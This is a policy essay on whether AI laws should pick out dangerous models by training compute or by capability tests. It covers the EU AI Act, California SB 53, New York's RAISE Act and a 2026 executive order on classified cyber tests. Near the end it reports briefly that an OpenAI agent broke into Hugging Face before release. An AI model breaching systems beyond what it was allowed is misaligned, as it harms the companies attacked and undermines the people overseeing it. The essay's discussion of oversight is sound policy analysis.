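Some of Hooker's examples concern models made from several parts. For a mixture-of-experts model, she recommended counting the compute used to train all the experts, not only those active at one time. An ensemble combines the results of separately trained models, so its training compute could be counted as that of one model or of all of them. A product may also pass a request through several small models in turn, or let a model use tools and work with other models. Each model might fall below the threshold even if the whole system was very capable.

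If the law counts every operation the chips perform in training, the mixture-of-experts problem mostly disappears, because each expert's training is already in the total. Ensembles and other combined systems are harder to handle because the order applied to individual models, and a better definition of an operation does not settle where one model ends and another begins.

Hooker criticizes the EU rule for counting only floating-point operations, since a developer could perhaps escape it by training with integer operations. She also objects to the US order, which counted both kinds equally, because less precise operations generally contribute less to performance. Heim and Koessler agree with her about the EU rule and recommend that it refer to "operations" instead.

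They are much less worried about the remaining details. The compute used for the largest models was growing about fourfold a year, so two methods whose results differed by a factor of two would be only six months of growth apart. That difference matters little to a regulator following the general trend, but a company whose planned run is close to the threshold still needs to know which method the law requires.

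The biggest disagreement concerns post-training. Heim and Koessler advise counting only pre-training, the main stage. Fine-tuning usually used about 1% as much compute as pre-training. The highest figure they knew of was 14%, apart from a small robotics model that used about 200%. Other companies often fine-tune a published model many times, and measuring every version would be impractical. But Heim and Koessler also report that post-training techniques can improve a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would. They suggest lowering the threshold to allow for this, perhaps by a factor of ten.

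The EU included post-training compute in its count, along with the compute used to generate synthetic training data. According to Pistillo and colleagues, California's SB 1047, a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have treated a covered model as a new one if someone fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^25 operations. The Commerce Department's proposed rule, published two months after Hooker's essay, addressed part of her complaint by giving more detail on how to count compute, but it never took effect.

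### Future harms and present ones

Hooker's fourth objection was that existing models were already causing harm, yet no deployed model had reached the order's threshold and only a handful would face the EU's. Larger models tend to produce more toxic text and can reveal memorised personal information, but Hooker pointed out that these problems occur far below either threshold. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper based on her essay, warned that the rules could draw people and money away from such near-term problems.

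Hooker was right about the executive order. Grok-3, the first released model thought to have passed the order's compute threshold, came out a month after Trump revoked the order.

Defenders of the US order's threshold reply that it was meant to cover no existing model. Heim and Koessler divide models into those above the frontier, which in 2024 meant between 10^26 and 10^27 operations, those at the frontier, between 10^25 and 10^26, and those below it. The US order covered only the first group, while the EU also covered the second. Covering the third would give a larger margin of safety, but many companies would have to report models that turned out to be harmless.

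They also say that most AI rules should not depend on compute at all. Hiring rules should deal with models that discriminate against job applicants, and copyright and privacy rules should apply to models of every size. Transformer adds racial bias and sexual images made without consent to the harms for which thresholds are unsuitable. The critics and the defenders therefore mostly agree about which harms a threshold can address, but disagree about whether it distracts governments from the rest.

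The order itself offers some evidence of distraction. Stanford HAI counted deadlines for about 91% of the requirements in section 4, which deals with safety and security, but for only about half of those on workers and on privacy. However, most of section 4 had nothing to do with compute thresholds. Very few companies would have had to report, so handling their reports was unlikely to take many people away from work on discrimination.

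### A filter and a verdict

Heim and Koessler say that Hooker's essay lacks nuance about what thresholds are for. They want to use compute as an initial filter to select models for a closer look. Decisions such as whether a developer may release a model or must add safeguards should, in their view, be based on tests of the model and an assessment of its risks. They would allow a few precautions in the meantime, provided that the developer could drop them if the tests showed they were unnecessary.

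In one of her examples, Hooker imagines two models trained with the same compute, only one of which has had safety training, and objects that a threshold treats them as equally risky. A threshold used as a filter should select both models, and tests can then distinguish them. Treating them alike would be absurd if the threshold were a final verdict on their risk. Hooker did not completely misunderstand the rules, though, since she describes them as triggers for reporting and scrutiny.

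Other laws work in a similar way. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they create. The number of users is easy to check, and regulators can use it to identify the platforms where harm would affect the most people, although a large number of users is not proof that a platform is harmful.

Heim and Koessler claim six useful features for training compute.

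| Feature | Why it helps | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Correlates with ability and risk | More compute reduces error, which usually improves ability | The relationship is crude and may weaken |
| Easy to measure | A developer can calculate it from the model's design and data | There is no standard method |
| Hard to evade | With the same methods, less compute gives a weaker model | Better methods need less compute |
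| Known early | A developer can estimate it before training starts | Post-training can add a lot of ability later |
| Open to outside checks | A cloud company can measure use without seeing the developer's secrets | Some developers own their chips |
| Correlates with cost | It spares small developers | Compute becomes cheaper, so more developers reach the threshold |

They acknowledge these limits, except the one about developers that own their chips, which Egan and Heim had raised in 2023. They estimated that a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, assuming a chip rental price they admit is optimistic.

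Testing abilities directly would track risk more closely, but nobody can test a model before training it. The tests are also expensive, and a developer could choose ones that understate its model's abilities. Heim and Koessler therefore want to use both, starting with training compute, which is cheaper to measure. They recommend that cruder measures trigger lighter duties. The US order fits this rule fairly well, since it required only reports. The EU demands more, including tests and steps to reduce risk, but it lets a developer argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold.

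When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked whether rules should depend on cost and computation or on a system's actual risks. Transformer answered that a regulator needs some way to decide which models to test. Fully testing every new model would ruin many start-ups and waste effort on thousands of models that nobody expects to be dangerous. If testers found nothing dangerous in the largest models, the government could raise the threshold for testing.

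This is a strong reply to anyone who wants to test every model, but a regulator can also use several filters. The EU's list of criteria also includes a model's abilities and its number of users, and the European Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold. Pistillo and colleagues discuss adding a financial condition, as SB 1047 did by covering only models whose training compute cost more than $100 million. They also suggest a lower threshold for open models, because a developer cannot recall published weights. That would partly address the fine-tuning problem that Narayanan and colleagues raised.

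Pistillo and colleagues also consider what might happen without any threshold. If someone sued a developer over harm caused by its model, a court could treat very high training compute as one sign that the developer should have foreseen the danger, and weigh it against other evidence, such as the model's safeguards.

### The dangerous models a filter misses

A compute threshold can catch a harmless model (a false positive) or miss a dangerous one (a false negative). False positives place little burden on companies when compute is used only as a filter. Under the US order, a company only had to file reports, and tests could then clear a harmless model.

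The filter does not reduce false negatives, because a model below the threshold is never tested. Heim and Koessler rely partly on other regulation to catch the dangerous ones. Transformer accepts that some would escape and considers this a reasonable tradeoff for exempting the rest. It may be reasonable if such models are rare or do limited damage, but it is harder to accept if a single one could help someone start an epidemic.

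The order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models to try to deal with this problem, but the threshold produced apparent false positives almost at once, which shows how hard the problem is to solve by counting operations. Hooker cites an estimate that xTrimoPGLM, a Chinese protein model, had exceeded the threshold by a factor of six, and several other models were within a factor of ten of it. She saw no sign that these models were decidedly more dangerous than earlier ones.

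The threshold also missed models that could work with biological sequences but were trained mostly on other kinds of data. Hooker's examples are Galactica-120B, a large model trained on scientific text, and a version of Meta's Llama adapted for proteins. Pistillo and colleagues add that a regulator might find it technically difficult to verify how much biological data a developer had used.

Their most alarming example is MegaSyn, a program that designs drug molecules. When researchers set it to look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. These included known chemical weapons and new compounds that it predicted would be at least as deadly. The result suggests that a program's original purpose may do little to limit its use, though it does not show that anyone could make the compounds. MegaSyn works with chemical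 molecules, not biological sequences, so the 10^23 threshold would not have covered it however much compute its developers had used.

Heim and Koessler say they are uncertain whether the biological threshold makes sense, because researchers know little about scaling laws in biology and data quality seems to matter much more there. Specialised biological tools also need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to catch them would cover many laboratories. Heim and Koessler think a threshold might work better for language models trained on biological data, such as ESM3, but the evidence for that is also limited.

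Selecting biological models by capability fits the danger better than selecting them by compute. In a report on open models, the US telecommunications agency NTIA wrote that sufficiently capable biological design tools "of any scale" belong in the discussion. Narayanan and colleagues preferred to control what an attacker would need after using the model, for instance by having companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their customers. That protection works regardless of the model's size, and even if the attacker used a textbook instead.

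### How many models the thresholds will catch

A fixed threshold also creates more work every year, because more models cross it. In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models were above 10^25 FLOP and two were above 10^26. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028.

They first projected that the total compute available for AI would grow about fourfold a year. They assigned 40% of it to training released models before 2027 and 30% from 2027. They then divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in recent years. In 2023, for example, about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions to get a range for each year.

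| Models counted | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 FLOP | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
| New that year, within a factor of ten of the largest | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

The first figure is the median, with the 90% range in brackets. The first three rows are year-end running totals.

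Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023 and found that the actual numbers always fell within their ranges. This supports the method less than it seems to, because they built the model with data from the same years. Their forecast agrees fairly well with Epoch AI's projection of about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, though both rely on Epoch AI's data. No known training run has yet passed 10^27, which is at the bottom of their range for 2026.

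These figures count models, and the number of companies with legal duties could be higher or lower. Some developers will never offer their models in the EU, but the database leaves out many less prominent models, and companies that modify someone else's model may acquire duties of their own.

If the forecast is roughly right, a threshold of 10^26 that covered no models in mid-2024 would cover about 80 four and a half years later. Officials could raise the threshold to limit their workload, but improvements in algorithms are a reason to lower it. Heim and Koessler expect that regulators will have to weigh these pressures repeatedly, and recommend that they review the threshold at least every few months. That is a demanding schedule for a government, but Pistillo and colleagues suggest that Congress could let an agency change a threshold first and invite public comments afterwards.

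Hooker proposed replacing the fixed threshold with a relative one. She wanted extra scrutiny for the top 5 to 10% of models, ranked by an index that combined compute with other measures of risk, such as tests of biological knowledge. Biological models could be ranked separately. She cited the EU's poverty line as an example, since it is set at 60% of median income and moves as incomes change. She also wanted governments to define FLOP properly, state which risks worried them, and seek technical reports from a range of experts before setting any threshold.

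Most of this advice is compatible with using compute as a filter. The percentile threshold is harder to reconcile with it, because a regulator would need information about every model to work out which were in the top 10%. If the index included test results, even the smallest developers would have to provide them. Developers also could not know before training whether a model would qualify, because that would depend on what other developers released that year.

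A threshold tied to the largest existing training run would be simpler. According to the last row of Kumar and Manning's table, a rule covering models within a factor of ten of the largest would catch about 15 new ones every year, a workload an agency could plan for. But such a threshold rises whenever someone trains a bigger model, even if the smaller ones are no safer. If a model trained with 10^26 operations could help someone make a weapon in 2026, a new model with the same ability would be just as dangerous in 2028, when the rule might no longer cover it.

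## Counting compute or testing capabilities: reasoning models and the June 2026 order

In September 2024, two months after Hooker published her critique of compute thresholds, OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model. A reasoning model writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. It learns to do this through reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards attempts that reach a correct result. OpenAI published a chart showing that o1's scores on a hard mathematics exam rose as OpenAI used more compute for reinforcement learning, and also as the finished model used more on each problem. Reinforcement learning is part of training, but the compute used to answer is inference compute, which neither the 2023 order nor the EU's AI Act counts.

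### Inference compute and the training total

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gave a rule of thumb for how far inference can replace training. Earlier research suggested that using ten times as much inference compute on a task often improves the result as much as 3 to 10 times as much pre-training would. Ord took a value inside that range, which amounts to

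equivalent training compute = actual training compute × (increase in inference compute)^0.7

In his example, a developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the 2023 order's threshold, and then gives it 10,000 times the usual inference compute. The formula gives

10^24 × (10^4)^0.7 = 10^26.8, or about 6 × 10^26 FLOP

which Ord rounds up to 10^27. The ends of the range give anything from 10^26 to 10^28, so the example is a rough guide at best.

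Ord also identified limits that make the problem smaller than the formula implies. Many techniques stop helping once inference compute passes a certain point, although OpenAI had shown that its o3 model could make use of 10,000 times as much as its smallest reasoning model. The gains are also uneven, and are largest for tasks that take people a long time or have answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming.

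Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek show both the gain and its unevenness. DeepSeek built V3, released in December 2024, and the reasoning model R1, released a month later, from the same base model. It has 37 billion active parameters and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

for each. By DeepSeek's later figures, turning the base model into R1 added only about 5% to the chip-hours. On the 2024 problems of AIME, an American school mathematics competition, V3 scored 39.2% and R1 scored 79.8%. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the scores were much closer, at 88.5% and 90.8%. A regulator looking only at training compute would have seen two nearly identical models, both at about a third of the EU's threshold.

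The extra inference compute is needed every time someone uses the model. If a model needs 100 times as much inference compute, the same chips can handle only a hundredth as many tasks. Ord therefore expects stolen or published weights to be worth less to anyone without a lot of chips. Inference scaling makes total training compute a worse guide to what a model can do, but it also makes widespread use of that ability depend more on the supply of chips.

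### Reinforcement learning, distillation and training at several sites

Heim and Koessler had advised regulators in 2024 to count only pre-training, because later stages usually added about 1%. But when xAI presented Grok 4 in July 2025, it indicated that reinforcement learning had taken about as much compute as pre-training, so counting only pre-training would roughly halve the model's total. Counting every stage of training fixes that omission, but it would not have helped with R1, whose reinforcement learning used little compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) describes this as a general pattern, in which the additional training that lets a model benefit from longer reasoning can bring large gains with very little compute and data.

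Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, also breaks the link between compute and ability. The smaller model gains some of the ability that the larger one needed a great deal of compute to acquire, but its compute total does not include the larger model's training. DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning produced using R1. The smaller model scored 55.5% on the same AIME problems, well above V3, which is many times its size.

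This is a weaker objection to using compute as an early warning, because somebody has to train the stronger model first, and a threshold can alert a government at that point. Reasoning models are a more serious problem because a new ability might first appear in a model below the threshold, through better reinforcement learning or much more inference.

Dean Ball, a policy writer who later worked in the Trump White House, raised a different difficulty in autumn 2024 in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*. Developers had good reasons to spread a training run over several data centres. For example, a company could find two gigawatts of electricity in each of five places instead of ten gigawatts in one. This is technically hard because the sites must keep exchanging updates to the model's weights, and even the speed of light in a fibre-optic cable limits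 how fast they can do so. Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites because it requires fewer of these exchanges, as *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* notes.

Spreading a training run across several sites does not change the number of operations, and the developer can still add them up, but a cloud company's records or an inspection of one building may cover only part of the total. Decentralised training therefore undermines outside checks and know-your-customer rules more than it undermines a rule that makes developers report their own figures. Ball did not expect leading American companies to hide their training this way. He also thought it unlikely that anyone would train advanced models on millions of home computers, and he did not know whether a run could span data centres with different owners or different kinds of chip.

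Ord saw a serious difficulty with counting inference toward legal compute thresholds, though this would be an obvious fix and *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* recommends including inference in any measure of performance. The thresholds are meant to identify dangerous models, but a total that included inference would depend on what each user did with the model, so the same weights could be below the threshold for one customer and above it for another.

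Ord suggested a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP of pre-training, for models trained to use a lot of inference. That would have covered R1. But developers now train most of their leading language models this way, so the lower threshold would soon be the only one that mattered, and it would apply to far more companies.

### Lawmakers who kept a number

The EU still uses the lowest general compute threshold in any major law. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which bring extra duties. The European Commission can change the threshold without new legislation. An internal note in February 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In *AI model providers'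 outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported that by April the Commission had still not committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had urged one. He noted that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months, and that the rules would become enforceable in August.

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, sets its compute threshold at 10^26 operations. The law counts both integer and floating-point operations, and it adds the compute used for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification to that of the original training run. Without this rule, later reinforcement learning would go uncounted. Inference by users is still left out. The law also requires a state agency to recommend updates to its definitions every year.

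Under SB 53, anyone who trains a model above the threshold must report serious safety incidents, among other duties. Only developers whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year have the heavier duties, which include publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

New York's RAISE Act was at first more complicated than California's law but ended up close to it. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models above 10^26 operations whose compute had cost more than $100 million. According to JD Supra, it also covered a smaller model distilled from one of these if the smaller model's compute had cost more than $5 million. This directly addressed the objection about distillation. Governor Hochul negotiated amendments before signing the bill in December. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute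 Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version follows California's law on which models are covered. California's law has no explicit rule on distilled models.

Hochul signed the amended act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives the act's compute threshold as 10^26 integer or floating-point operations and its revenue test as $500 million. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amendment reduced the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that meets the revenue test. Davis Polk reports that an office within the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the act.

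In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, a worldwide system of export controls on AI chips. According to Kumar and Manning, the framework also defined "controlled models" as those trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the 2023 order. Companies would have needed a licence to export the weights of such a model to many countries, unless the weights were already public. The licence requirement was much stricter than the 2023 order's reporting requirement, and it went against Heim and Koessler's advice to attach lighter duties to cruder measures.

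The rule on weights was never tested in practice because the Commerce Department rescinded the framework in May 2025, before companies had to comply. The Trump administration promised a replacement, but its form and timing were unclear, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

| Rule | What brings a model or developer under it | Further test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
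| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP in training | Commission can also designate models by ability or impact | Applies since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, including later training | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | In force from January 2027 |
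| AI Diffusion Framework | More than 10^26 operations | Exempted published weights | Rescinded in May 2025 |
| Executive Order 14409 | Classified tests of cyber ability | Participation is voluntary | Framework finished but unpublished |

The states' thresholds may also face federal opposition. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the June 2026 order lists a December 2025 order meant to protect AI companies from having to comply with many different state laws.

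### Executive Order 14409

The federal government turned to capability tests after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026) on 2 June, and the Federal Register published it three days later. The order gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified tests for advanced cyber abilities and to decide what result would make a system a "covered frontier model". It contains no compute threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether each model qualifies after consulting other officials.

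The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A company can ask whether a model it is developing would be covered. If so, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that nothing in this section authorises a mandatory licence or approval process for new models.

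This wording resulted from a late fight inside the administration. Trump had cancelled a stricter version more than a week earlier. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, his adviser David Sacks then secured the 30-day limit, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, and kept participation voluntary when others wanted it compulsory. Sacks also pushed for the language against licensing.

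The agencies met their deadline, but the public cannot judge what they produced. A White House official told Axios on 3 August that the framework was complete and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that companies at a meeting the next day agreed to the arrangement. The tests and their thresholds are classified, and the White House decided not to publish the framework, although The Next Web pointed out that it is unclassified.

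People briefed on the meeting described some of the contents to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The framework reportedly defines a covered model as a closed one with "state-of-the-art" abilities that poses "national-security risks", but clearly defines neither term. During the government's review, a developer would have to keep the model in a secure environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who used it. The framework excludes open models, which is striking if the worry is misuse, because nobody can recall an open model's weights and the EU applies its threshold to open and closed models alike.

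Axios's *Scoop* (September 2026) reported that companies at the August meeting could not scan or photograph the final text and were largely relying on memory. One source said the definition amounted to the government telling companies, "you know when you're making a new frontier model". This may work for three or four laboratories that talk to officials every week, but it is little help to a company that did not attend, whereas any developer can compare its own training compute with a published threshold.

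The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed the models it covers among the things outsiders could not establish. On 29 September, the White House announced a further order on "super intelligence" and an accord with industry. The vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

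### How voluntary the reviews are

The government had begun to influence releases before the framework existed. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and Anthropic had to withdraw them from public use. Two weeks later OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, and said the government had asked it to. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributed this to pressure from the administration. On 8 July, 12 days after the limited release, the press reported that officials had cleared a general release.

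In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner, who also wrote the October list of open questions, argued that these steps together amount to licensing. His publisher, the Center for American Progress, is a think tank close to the Democratic Party with a plain interest in criticising Trump. But Conner accepts that the controls on Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have imposed them. His main complaint is that no statute sets the standard, and that neither the public nor a court can check whether officials apply it evenly. OpenAI presented its delay as cooperation, so the evidence that it felt threatened is circumstantial. Still, it had good reason to agree to the delay, having just seen a competitor lose its newest products.

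Export law was poorly suited to this. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog explains that Commerce could in principle have listed the models as controlled items, but a year earlier it had rescinded the framework containing the category that would have covered model weights. If these models had used enough compute to cross the 10^26 threshold, officials might have had a clearer legal basis for controlling them abroad, but crossing it would not have shown that the models were good at hacking.

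### An early warning or a direct test

A capability test has an advantage over a count of operations because it measures what worries the government. A model that can break into a bank's computers is dangerous whether its developer used 10^24 operations or 10^27. Tests also avoid most of the objections in this section because they can detect an ability regardless of whether it came from pre-training, reinforcement learning or another company's model.

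The main drawback of testing is that it happens late. Under the 2023 order, the government would have learned of a training run when it was planned, but testing can't begin until a model exists. In August, officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, which makes the results more accurate but leaves less time to act on them. By then the developer's employees may have been using the model for months, and a thief may have had just as long to steal it. Axios reported that an OpenAI agent had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and treated the breach as an example of the harm an advanced model can cause before its release. The framework has no process for reporting such incidents publicly.

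A poor test result is also hard to interpret. It may mean that a model lacks an ability, or only that the testers did not find the right way to use it. Reasoning models make this worse, because their results depend on how much inference compute the testers allow. A model that fails with an hour of compute might succeed with a thousand hours, so testers have to guess how much a determined attacker would use. Ord's objection therefore still partly applies to capability tests, because testers must decide how much compute to allow.

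Capability tests also miss dangers they weren't designed to detect. The order's tests cover cyber abilities, so a model that was bad at hacking would pass them even if it could help someone make a biological virus. A compute threshold is less precise, but it can bring a model to a regulator's attention before anyone knows which of its abilities to worry about.

Finally, testing a model depends on its developer handing it over. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the voluntary system could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, if officials defined covered models narrowly, or if the review was too short. It added that storing sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers, a danger Sastry and colleagues had raised about compute reports.

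Compute thresholds and capability tests can serve different purposes. Tech Policy Press argued in August that either a public number or a classified test should serve only as an initial screen, paired with further testing, checks after major changes to a model, incident reports and the power to update the criteria. This proposal extends Heim and Koessler's filter to cover a model's whole life. The June order provides for tests but has no compulsory first step, so the government learns about a model when its developer chooses to mention it. Ball had described the practical aim of Biden's threshold as ensuring that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta talked to the government. The Trump administration has pursued much the same aim by inviting developers to participate.

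### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball considered Biden's compute threshold "a plausible first draft", but he doubted that any threshold would make rules aimed at individual models work. In a June 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, he and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed instead regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful AI. Regulators could identify these companies by their spending on AI research and development.

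Regulating the developer is attractive because a company changes more slowly than its models. Once covered, a developer stays covered whether its next model gains ability from pre-training, longer reasoning or distillation, and regardless of how many sites it uses for training. The duties can also cover conduct that a count of operations does not measure, such as how well the company protects its weights and what its staff do with unreleased models. Banking regulators similarly supervise a bank as a whole instead of approving each loan.

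California and New York partly base their rules on the company, using a revenue test, but the test applies only after the company has trained a model above 10^26 operations. A developer that reached the same abilities with less compute would escape both states' rules. Revenue also measures commercial success, not the capacity to build a dangerous model. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. New York's original definition of a large developer, one that had spent more than $100 million on compute to train frontier models, would have been a better test for such a company. It exempted universities doing academic research, so it would still have spared most of the developers that a revenue test is meant to protect.

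Regulating companies does least about small developers. A start-up that distils a strong model, or adds cheap reinforcement learning to one it downloaded, may have too little revenue and too small a research budget to be covered, even if the resulting model could help someone carry out a serious attack. Like the compute thresholds, this approach relies on the assumption that the largest companies will reach dangerous capabilities first.
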